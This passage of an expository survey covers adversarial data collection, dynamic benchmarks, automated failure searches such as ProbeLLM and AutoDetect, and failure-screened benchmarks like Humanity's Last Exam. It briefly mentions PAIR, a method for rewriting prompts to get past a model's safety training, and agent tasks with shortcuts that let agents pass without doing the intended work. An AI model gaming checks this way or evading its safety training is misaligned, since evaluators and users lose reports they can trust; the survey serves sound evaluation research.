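Bartolo and colleagues compared new questions with SQuAD questions that other people had written years before, under different conditions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed these differences in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned 741 writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. All worked from the same pool of passages, wrote five questions per passage, and got the same base pay. Those trying to fool a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question that succeeded.

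The researchers built three training sets of 11,330 questions each. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set. The second set contained two questions picked at random from the same five, and the third contained two ordinary questions about the same passage. The questions in the first two sets were all written to fool BERT, so comparing those sets isolates the effect of succeeding.

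On the tests from *Beat the AI*, questions that had fooled BERT were usually better training data than ordinary questions. For example, RoBERTa got 21.9% of the questions written to fool RoBERTa exactly right after training on the questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

The results were different on 12 existing datasets, which included biomedical questions, news, trivia and school exams. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool a model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points on six. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right, averaged over the 12 datasets from the scores Kaushik and colleagues give. The last two columns are for models that also trained on 23,100 questions from NaturalQuestions.

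| New training questions | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT with existing data | RoBERTa with existing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 23.4 | 38.0 | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 30.2 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary | 33.2 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 47.7 |
| None | – | – | 20.2 | 46.6 |

Adding the successful questions to RoBERTa's existing data lowered its average from 46.6 to 42.2. The questions did help BERT, which started with a much lower score, but ordinary questions helped it more.

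The random selection did better in every column than the questions chosen because they had fooled the model, so choosing questions this way made the data worse. One likely reason is that some answer keys were wrong, since the researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked.

Coverage is another likely reason. In the validation sets, 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of those that had fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT sees fewer questions about dates, which are common in ordinary tests. It sees more arithmetic, which may explain the main exception among the 12 datasets. On DROP, which has many questions about numbers, RoBERTa scored 34.1% after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. DROP's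 question writers also had to write questions that a model got wrong.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The experiment by Kaushik and colleagues had only one round. If writers avoid dates because the model is good at them, and the model then gets worse at dates, writers should return to them in a second round. Over many rounds, writers might cover most of what a task involves. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with 20 rounds of data collection for NLI.

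To make that affordable, they used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. In each round, three groups of writers produced 550 statements each. One group wrote with no model. Another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and the third tried to fool a copy that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other people labelled each statement, and the researchers discarded it if too few agreed. This left about 7,000 statements per group.

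The statements became more demanding when the model kept changing. In the last round, one writer working without a model stated the name of Faraday's mother. Another, writing against the updated model, stated that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which requires counting relatives across the passage.

For the test, three of the researchers and five other NLI specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages, without using a model. They dropped 21 as ambiguous. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy. After that, the advantage disappeared, and by round 20 the model trained on statements written against the updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%.

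This is better evidence of general improvement than a gain on another adversarial test, because the specialists had not chosen their statements to fool a model. The data also helped a different model, ALBERT, which scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed opponent and 85.8% with data from the updated one. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the updated opponent's data than with ordinary data, so some of the benefit to RoBERTa may have come from RoBERTa being the opponent.

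### Does the reply answer the objection?

Training on questions that fooled BiDAF helped RoBERTa, and training on statements that fooled RoBERTa helped ALBERT. This suggests that failure cases teach more than the weaknesses of the one model they fooled. Results from Kaushik and colleagues do support the concern that failure cases leave out too much else. Wallace and colleagues argue that these omissions shrink if people keep searching for failures and the model keeps changing.

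Their test supports that reply only for new statements about the same ten passages. The model had seen around 700 training statements about each passage, so it may have become better at reasoning about text in general or just learned more thoroughly what these ten passages imply. To check, the researchers ran the three final models on MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether a model is misled when two sentences share words. All three scored about the same as the model they had started from, so twenty rounds had produced no measurable benefit outside the ten passages.

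Ten passages may also have been too few to learn a general skill from, which could explain that result. Repeating the experiment on a large scale would be expensive. Adversarial NLI has about 10,800 passages, with an average of 15 training examples each. Writing 700 examples per passage would mean about 7.5 million in total, which would cost roughly $7.5 million at $1 each. The long-run claim is therefore plausible but untested for language in general.

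Besides running more rounds than the earlier experiment, Wallace and colleagues had every training statement checked, which removes many of the false failures that probably hurt Kaushik's models. By round 20, even the data written against the fixed opponent were better than ordinary data, though not as good as the data written against the updated one. Updating the opponent helped, but a good part of the advantage came from having enough carefully checked adversarial data.

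Theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that more rounds always help. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version of the procedure in which people find all of a model's errors in every round. Each new model trains on a mixture of the original data and all earlier models' errors, and is wrong on at most a fraction ε of that mixture.

Suppose the first model is wrong on a fraction ε of all cases, and those errors make up half of the second model's training mixture. If the second model were wrong on more than a fraction 2ε of those errors, its error on the whole mixture would exceed its limit of ε. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases, or 0.02% when ε is 1%. A third model trained in the same way allows a majority vote, which fails only where at least two of the three are wrong, so its error is also proportional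 to ε².

The guarantee stops improving after three rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems the error stays around ε² however many rounds follow, because later models can get cases wrong that earlier ones got right. They saw similar stalls in simulations on two popular datasets. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a good model's answers to mislabelled items are always counted as failures, so these items take up a growing share of the data.

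The proof covers the worst case, so real projects will not necessarily stall. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the advantage over ordinary data appeared only after the fourth round. Still, the theory suggests that developers should keep testing old material as they add rounds, and check labels more strictly as real failures become rare.

### The same question with newer models

People still write questions to fool models, mainly for tests. These tests can go out of date. For example, *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compared people's answers with models' answers and found that one such test, Bamboogle, had become easier for models than for people.

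Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested training on failures with GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 SNLI examples and used the result to label 10,000 more. Then they replaced up to 500 of the original examples for each label with ones the model had got wrong, and fine-tuned again from the start. In another version, they added the examples about which the model was least certain. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

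H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i. Entropy is highest when the model considers all three labels equally likely.

On six difficult NLI tests, including the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the model averaged 59.6% with the original examples, 59.4% with the misclassified ones and 61.1% with the uncertain ones. The gain from uncertain examples was statistically significant only after the researchers increased the number of training runs from five to 20.

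Wrong labels were again a likely cause. One of the researchers checked 50 examples of each kind and disagreed with the label on 54% of the misclassified examples, 24% of the uncertain ones and 4% of those from the original data. NLI labels are partly a matter of opinion, but the difference is large. When a capable model confidently disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong.

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini had averaged 64.8% on these difficult tests. Even the best choice of examples recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost by fine-tuning on SNLI. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one used ordinary examples that the model happened to get wrong, and it had only one round. It is evidence against training on unchecked failures, but it provides little evidence about repeated rounds with careful checking.

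*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model both to solve mathematics questions and to write misleading hints for them. This largely avoided the labelling problem, because a hint does not change the question and the known answer stays correct.

The model first tries each problem several times without a hint, then several times with each hint it has written. The reward for a hint is

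success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint.

If the model solves a problem on seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 0.5. If it solves the problem only once in eight attempts without the hint, the reward cannot exceed 0.125. The rule therefore favours hints that mislead the model on problems it can normally solve. Both roles share the same weights, so the opponent changes throughout training, as it did for Wallace's third group of writers.

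For three model sizes between 4 and 30 billion parameters, average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.2, 9.1 and 7.2 points. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues' comparisons ruled out extra computation and a fixed training curriculum as explanations. Hints written by the smallest model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by 4 to 5 points, so the weaknesses they exploited were not unique to that model.

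Because the benchmarks measure more than resistance to bad hints, this is stronger evidence of wider improvement than a gain on adversarial tests alone. But the model also continued to train on the original problems throughout. Bartolo's models similarly did best when their training data included ordinary questions. The benchmarks were also all in mathematics, where software can check the answers.

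## Searching for failure modes automatically: ProbeLLM

In adversarial data collection, people wrote the questions and a model tried to answer them. By 2024 researchers were also using language models to write the questions and decide what to ask next. This made searching much cheaper, but people no longer read every question before the model's answer counted as a failure.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom et al., 2024) searched for difficult topics rather than single questions. GPT-4 proposed topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, and wrote 50 questions on each. Another model answered them, and GPT-4 used that model's scores to propose harder topics. The system finally chose the topic with the highest value of novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. Difficulty is the best model's error rate, separability measures how far apart the models' scores are, and novelty is high when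 existing benchmarks would not have predicted the models' ranking. In history, the best model got 44% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% when GPT-4 had no feedback and 10% on existing benchmarks. GPT-4 based its reference answers on Wikipedia articles or computed them in Python, but human checkers still found errors in 5% of the questions. AutoBencher also identifies only topics, which is useful for ranking models but doesn't show what kind of mistakes they make. Gemini Pro, for example, fell from about sixth place in economics to sixteenth on Fordism.

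*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses language models in three roles to look for the weaknesses of one model at a time. An examiner divides a task into topics, a questioner writes questions on each topic, and an assessor studies the failures and suggests further topics. The questioner bases new questions on those the model has answered worst so far. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and scored the model's replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less counted as a failure. When three people checked a sample of 150 items, they judged only 87.3% of the reference answers correct.

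Wrong reference answers do more harm in a search than in a fixed benchmark, because the search can use the false failures they cause as examples for new questions. AutoDetect's questioner does this, whereas AdaTest's users removed false failures by hand.

### How ProbeLLM searches

ProbeLLM (Huang et al., 2026) works with a fixed number of questions and uses tools to check its reference answers. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from Go programs, to try many branches of a tree and return more often to the promising ones. Each node in the tree is a question, and ProbeLLM writes new questions as the tree grows, whereas a capability tree organizes existing questions by skill.

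1. The system puts questions from an existing benchmark to the target model until it has collected some failures. These become the starting points of two trees, one for broad exploration and one for local variation.
2. It chooses one of the trees and moves down it, from parent to child, until it reaches a question that has room for another child.
3. A language model, the generator, writes a new question. For broad exploration, the system groups the existing questions by content, shows the generator one from each group, and instructs it to choose a different topic. For local variation, the generator keeps the topic and changes details such as names or quantities.
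4. The generator can run Python code or search the web to work out the correct answer or check it. If its code still fails after three retries, the system discards the question.
5. The target model answers, and GPT-5.2 compares the reply with the reference answer. The system then updates its count of tries and failures for every question on the path it took through the tree.

The software that Huang and colleagues released uses web searches mainly for broad exploration and a rewording tool for local variation. It can use Python for both.

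To choose between children, the system calculates a score for each one and takes the highest:

f / n + β √(ln N / n)

n is the number of times the search has tried this branch, f is the number of those tries that produced a failure, and N is the number of tries for the parent. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far. The second term is larger for branches with few tries, and β controls its weight. The search uses the same kind of rule to choose between broad exploration and local variation.

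Suppose β is 1 and the parent has 12 tries. One child has produced 6 failures in 10 tries, and another has produced 1 in 2. Their scores are

- 6/10 + √(ln 12 / 10) ≈ 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10
- 1/2 + √(ln 12 / 2) ≈ 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61

The search picks the child with only two tries, although its failure rate is lower, because two tries are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If that child later reaches 4 failures in 8 tries, its score drops to 1.10. The other child's score rises slightly, to 1.14, because the parent now has 18 tries, so the search switches back.

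The formula counts every failure equally, even one that closely resembles earlier failures. Ideally, Huang and colleagues would have maximised a total that counts failures from each failure mode only up to a cap. That total is hard to optimise directly, partly because the system groups failures into modes only after the search ends. Variety therefore depends mostly on the broad exploration and on a limit on each question's children.

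### From failures to failure modes

After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures. GPT-5.2 compares each wrong reply with the reference answer and describes the error. An embedding model then converts the question and this description into a single vector. A vector based on the question alone would mostly reflect its subject, so two unrelated mistakes on database questions might end up close together.

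The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups failures whose vectors lie in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. For each cluster, a language model receives a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. The language model then describes what the failures have in common and where they stop.

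The correct answers help avoid the false patterns that misled people in Johnson and colleagues' experiment with image models. If a model fails on one time zone conversion but succeeds on a nearly identical one, "fails at time zones" is too broad a description.

One failure mode that ProbeLLM found is in database design. A model was asked to design a library database that stores each fact only once. It correctly created a separate table for authors but also left an author column in the table of books, so a change to an author's name would have to be made in both places. ProbeLLM's description attributes such errors to copying common templates without checking the rules, but this explanation is a language model's guess, since only the errors themselves are visible in the replies.

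*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later tested such explanations for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. For each failure, it proposed a cause and wrote new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped without saving its report, a new task might require it to query a database and save the result. The same agent then attempted the new tasks.

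Of the 119 explanations tested, 94 were tested on at least three new tasks. For 48 of those 94, the failure did not recur on any new task, and for only 20 did it recur on at least two thirds of the new tasks. Some explanations may have been wrong, and some failures may have depended on details of the original task. Each of ProbeLLM's failure modes draws on several failures, so it has more support than a single failed attempt would provide. But those failures may be variations on one question, and ProbeLLM does not test its descriptions on new questions after writing them.

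### What the error rates mean

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, SuperGLUE tests language understanding, and MBPP consists of short Python exercises. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. For each model, the search used GPT-5.2 to write up to 100 questions per benchmark. The table shows the error rates of six of the models on these questions.

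| Model | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 47 | 39 | 39 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 36 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | 43 | 46 | 41 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 50 | 62 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 65 | 76 | 71 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 71 | 90 | 75 | 78 |

The search started from MMLU questions that Grok-4.1-fast had failed, generated new ones, and kept returning to the branches that produced failures. The 47% is the share of the search's questions that exposed a failure, not the model's error rate on MMLU.

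The difference can be large. For example, a model might fail 60% of questions about operations on binary numbers and 10% of all others. Its error rate would be 12.5% on a benchmark where 5% of the questions are about binary numbers, but a search that used 80% of its budget on binary numbers would have a yield of 50% with the same model.

The yield also depends on which model writes the questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and the MMLU questions, it was 38% with GPT-5.2 as the generator, 28% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 67% with Llama 3.3 70B. Huang and colleagues take the results with different generators as a sign that the method is robust and works better with stronger generators. But Llama 3.3 70B is an older and generally weaker model than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so part of its higher yield may come from faulty questions.

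Comparisons between models are therefore rough, though large differences are probably real. In a separate set of runs, the average yield fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. The yield also fell from 81% for an early Mistral 7B to 57% for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from December 2025, but the number of clusters stayed at 16.

Across the 12 models, yield and the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.86. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with more errors have more varied failure modes. That may be true, but the clustering algorithm could also produce more clusters just because it has more failures to group.

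In their work on ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues warn against comparing models by what an adaptive search finds. For example, the search found 16 groups of failures when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in one agent program and 52 when it ran in another, but it wrote different tasks for each. To compare agents fairly, the researchers ran them on the same tasks, with 18 attempts per agent. Failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers picked tasks that separated the agents well, so these figures are not typical error rates.

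### Are the failures real?

Five annotators with a background in computer science checked samples of ProbeLLM's output. They judged about 94% of the questions answerable and 96% unambiguous, and they judged 94% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts on whether replies matched the reference answers. They also looked at sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They rated the descriptions of failure modes between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, specificity and usefulness.

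ProbeLLM's reference answers are more accurate than AutoDetect's were in AutoDetect's own check, but the remaining errors matter more as models improve. If six reference answers in 100 are wrong and the model answers all six questions correctly, the search will record six false failures. That would be about an eighth of the 47 failures recorded for Grok-4.1-fast on MMLU. GPT-5.2 failed only 21% of the questions that started from SuperGLUE, so six false failures in 100 would be more than a quarter of its failures on those questions.

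Checking answers by running code does not catch every fault, at least in more complicated tests. ProbeAgent's tasks had to pass an automatic check that a reference solution succeeded and that doing nothing failed. A second model then reviewed the tasks that passed and rejected 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Questions with short answers allow fewer such shortcuts, but they can still be ambiguous or have more than one correct answer.

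Between 32% and 51% of the failures that ProbeLLM found, depending on the model, did not fit into any cluster. The clusters also changed somewhat with the clustering algorithm's settings. Among pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, the average pair did so under 55% to 82% of the settings across models. At the lower end, almost half of the settings separated the average pair, though Huang and colleagues consider the clusters stable.

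### Comparison with earlier methods, and cost

With Llama 3.1 8B as the target and GPT-5.2 as the generator, ProbeLLM's yield was 71% to 90% across the five benchmarks. The yield was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past a model's safety training. ProbeLLM's clustering left out 37% of failures, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

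The methods were not tested under equal conditions. Huang and colleagues ran their own versions of AutoDetect and PAIR in 200 short trials each. AutoDetect had at most three rounds per trial to find a weakness, while ProbeLLM started from known failures and could follow them for 100 steps. PAIR was designed for a different task, and Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a point of reference only.

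The failures ProbeLLM found formed more clusters than failures on existing benchmarks did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's benchmark failures formed two clusters averaging 114 failures each, while its failures in ProbeLLM's search formed 11 clusters averaging about 14. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them again, few clusters contained failures from both, so ProbeLLM was evidently finding failures unlike those in the benchmarks. The number of clusters is harder to interpret, because local variation produces sets of very similar questions, which naturally form small, dense clusters.

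Each ProbeLLM test question cost less than 10 cents on average, including writing it, checking the answer and judging the model's reply, so 500 questions for one model cost less than $50. AutoBencher cost about $15 per run in 2024.

### Training on the failures

Huang and colleagues also used the failures to train two models with reinforcement learning. Each model trained on a mix of questions it had failed and questions it had answered correctly. The latter were meant to keep it from losing existing abilities. The model generated eight answers to each question, and GPT-5.2 rewarded the correct ones.

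They then tested the models on two sets of questions. The first contained difficult questions that ProbeLLM had found, most of which the original model had answered incorrectly. Scores on this set rose as the training data grew to about 150 to 200 examples, then fell slightly with more. The second was a random sample of unused benchmark questions, and scores on it stayed about the same.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets contained too many similar failures, so the model learned narrow patterns, but they did not test this. A test could compare training on 300 examples from many failure modes with training on 300 from a few. If the explanation is correct, the more varied set should work better. The drop was small, so it could also be chance variation between training runs, like the differences Schröder saw when only the random seed changed.

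The gain on the difficult questions is weak evidence that the models became more capable. The test questions came from the same kind of search as the training questions, and some may have been variations of the training questions. The original model had failed most of the test questions, so regression to the mean would raise the score somewhat even without training. The researchers also didn't train a model on the same number of ordinary questions for comparison.

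The steady scores on the benchmark questions suggest that training did no broad harm, but they also show no wider benefit. This looks like overfitting to the discovered failures, but a large gain in a rare skill might barely change the score on a random sample of benchmark questions, just as losing one category might barely change ImageNet's overall score. New questions on the repaired skills, written without the search, would have been a better test.

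AutoDetect's training experiment gave clearer evidence of improvement on questions from outside the search. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 1,000 questions from the search, paired with GPT-4's answers, and tested them on existing benchmarks. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, including versions trained on questions from two other methods. Self-Instruct has a language model write varied questions without looking for failures. OPRO, as used here, searches for questions the model will fail, but doesn't divide the search into topics as AutoDetect does. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Yield is the percentage of instruction-following questions that the model failed while the questions were being written.

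| Source of training questions | Yield | IFEval score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 32.3 | 18.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 20.4 | 35.7 | 21.5 |
| OPRO | 72.9 | 34.8 | 21.3 |
| AutoDetect | 56.8 | 42.5 | 25.9 |

OPRO had the highest yield on instruction following, but it was not the best method for generating training questions. Its questions were no better for training than those from Self-Instruct, which did not look for failures. Cheng and colleagues found that OPRO kept returning to the same weaknesses, while AutoDetect's questions were more varied.

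Stronger models gained less. AutoDetect's data raised Llama 3 70B's score on IFEval from 76.9 to 79.1, but on GSM8K only from 92.2 to 92.4, where there was little room to improve. Its MATH score rose more, from 42.3 to 46.9. Some of Llama 2 7B's gain may also come from the answers written by GPT-4, which ProbeLLM's reinforcement learning did not provide.

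## Benchmarks made from questions that current models fail

ProbeLLM and AutoDetect look for the failures of one model at a time. Developers use benchmarks to compare many models, and a benchmark stops being useful for that once the best models get nearly everything right. By early 2025, for example, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU. One remedy is to build the next benchmark from questions that current models fail.

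The best-known of these benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe a corrected one in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

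### Screening the questions

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The screening went like this:

1. An expert writes a question with a short answer that is easy to check, along with a worked solution. Four models try it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question has no image, o1-mini and o1-preview try it too. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts.
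2. A question with an exact answer goes forward only if every model gets it wrong. A multiple-choice question can go forward if one model gets it right. About 13,000 questions passed.
3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees comment on each question, and the writer revises it. This left about 6,000 candidates.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers approve the final selection. The makers published 2,500 questions and kept others private, so that they could check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

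The exception for multiple-choice questions allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶), so a stricter rule would throw out most of the questions that models can answer only by guessing.

If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the makers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. The 70,000 attempts therefore probably include several versions of some questions. Crowdworkers had written adversarial questions in a similar way a few years earlier, but here the writers were specialists and the questions were tried on several models.

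After the release, the makers also looked for questions that models could answer only with a web search. They removed those whose answers were easy to find online, and Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, says some of the replacements came from a backup pool.

### From 8% to 74%

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that the makers measured on the corrected version. DeepSeek R1 cannot read images, so it answered only the text questions.

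| Model | Used for screening | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 8.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6 |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3 |

Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools for looking up facts or doing calculations, so the rise from 8% isn't due only to better models. Phan and colleagues also caution that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own.

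### Wrong answer keys collect among the failures

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, and 30 of them have a wrong answer key. A model answers 90% of the 970 sound questions correctly, so it fails 97. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, because a correct reply doesn't match the key. If the developer keeps only the failures, nearly 30 of the roughly 127 remaining questions are faulty, or about 24%, compared with 3% at the start.

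In general, if a fraction e of the keys are wrong and the model is right on a fraction a of the sound questions, the faulty share of the failures is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

When 3% of the collected questions have wrong answer keys, and the screening model never gives the answer in a wrong key, a model that gets half of the correctly keyed questions right will fail a set in which about 6% of the keys are wrong. For a model that gets 99% of them right, the share is 76%. Screening the same questions with a better model therefore produces a worse benchmark, because more of its keys are wrong as a share of the total.

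Screening with several models makes the problem worse, because a sound question is kept only if every model fails it, while a question with a wrong answer key is almost always kept. If three models each answered 90% of the sound questions correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, only about one of the 970 sound questions would remain alongside the 30 faulty ones, so about 97% of the remaining questions would be faulty. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the actual figure would lie between that and the 24% for a single model.

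HLE's writers were aiming for very hard questions, so the models failed many sound ones too. Even so, more than four fifths of the 70,000 attempts didn't stump the models, which left 13,000 questions for the reviewers. If, for illustration, 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the questions the reviewers received, so the reviewers might have had many errors to catch.

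Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were not well placed to catch wrong answers, because they didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, later used human experts and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research. About 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

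The makers had also run their own checks. They recruited students from top American universities to solve 200 questions, and the students, writers and organisers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The makers removed or revised similar questions, then repeated the exercise with another 200. They put the final expert disagreement rate at 15.4% for the whole public set.

A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found that about 18% were disputed. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI conclude that such audits need several reviewers and a reply from the question's writer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions rest on contributors' own experiments,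 and some multiple-choice questions only call for the most plausible option.

These are good reasons to think 29% is too high, but 18% is still almost one question in five. If an answer depends on a contributor's own laboratory experience, outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a mistake.

HLE's makers say that its overall rate of disputed answer keys is in line with other well-known benchmarks. But wrong keys account for a larger share of failures when a model does better. If all the disputed keys were wrong, they would account for at most 17% of o1's failures, because o1 failed 92% of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 failed only 25.8%, so the same keys could account for up to 60% of its failures. Under the same assumption, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score about 85%. The real proportions are probably lower, since a disputed key is not necessarily wrong,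 but a developer who now collected HLE failures as training data would have to check them carefully.

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its main index. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, now lists HLE as a legacy test.

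### Are the screening models at a disadvantage?

Two equally good models, A and B, might each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 500 that both get right. If a developer keeps only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 25%, since B can answer 100 of them. If the developer instead keeps the 400 that B failed, the scores are reversed.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang and colleagues used 18 models to filter easy questions out of existing tests. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could change a lot depending on which model did the filtering. Filtering also tended to keep questions whose labels people disagreed about, so the comparisons came to depend on the most disputed questions.

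Later developers have mostly responded by screening with several models. HLE used models from three companies, which at least avoids giving one company's rivals an obvious advantage. The scores don't show a large handicap for the models used for screening either. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet weren't used for screening, and both scored about the same as o1, which was. This is only rough evidence, because the models aren't exactly comparable.

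The models used to screen the questions scored above zero on the benchmark because they sometimes succeed on a second try, an example of regression to the mean. The benchmark's makers could have screened the questions repeatedly to remove these successes, but chose not to. They warn that small differences between scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Screening also affects what HLE shows about confidence. The makers had each model state how sure it was of its answer and compared this with its accuracy. The error was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-5, and the makers conclude that models often fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. But suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. On a benchmark containing only the other 100 questions, it will look very overconfident. Some of the error measured for the screening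 models must come from this selection. GPT-5's result is more informative because GPT-5 was not used to screen the questions.

The benchmark's questions were already public when GPT-5 and other newer models came out, so the models' developers could have trained on them, accidentally or deliberately. For that reason, the benchmark's makers list these models separately.

### Feeding failures into new questions

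A thousand experts wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and two years later models answer most of them correctly. Several research groups are therefore trying to build benchmarks that language models automatically update with new questions.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work together in a simulated house. Each agent sees only part of the house and can send only a few messages. If one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm this from a different room, the first must realise that its partner can't see the bowl.

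An AI coding agent writes the tasks, starting from examples in the existing collection. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed make up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. The new tasks join the collection and can serve as examples later, so the difficulty should keep rising as models improve.

Failed tasks are risky examples because agents may have failed them only because they were impossible. The researchers guard against this in three ways. Software checks the goal, which the coding agent writes in a formal planning language. Two language models then rate the task, and both must accept it. Finally, agents attempt the task with all the private information shared among them, and the researchers reject the task if the agents still fail. This last check is stronger than a second opinion on an answer key, since agents must complete the task.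 It also removes tasks that are difficult only because the agents can't find their way around.

On comparable parts of the two sets, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of its attempts at standard tasks and 6.7% of its attempts at hard ones. GPT-5.4 completed 17.5% and 3.3%. None of the seven models tested completed any hard task in all three of its attempts. This is unsurprising, because a model with a 6.7% chance on every task would succeed three times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Since every model scored zero on this measure, it can't be used to rank them.

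The hard tasks were easier in one respect. When the researchers separately asked the agents what their partners knew, Gemini-Pro's success rate rose from 27.5% on the standard tasks to 63.3% on the hard ones. Starting from failures produced tasks in which agents more often knew what their partners knew but did not act on it.

### Letting several models decide
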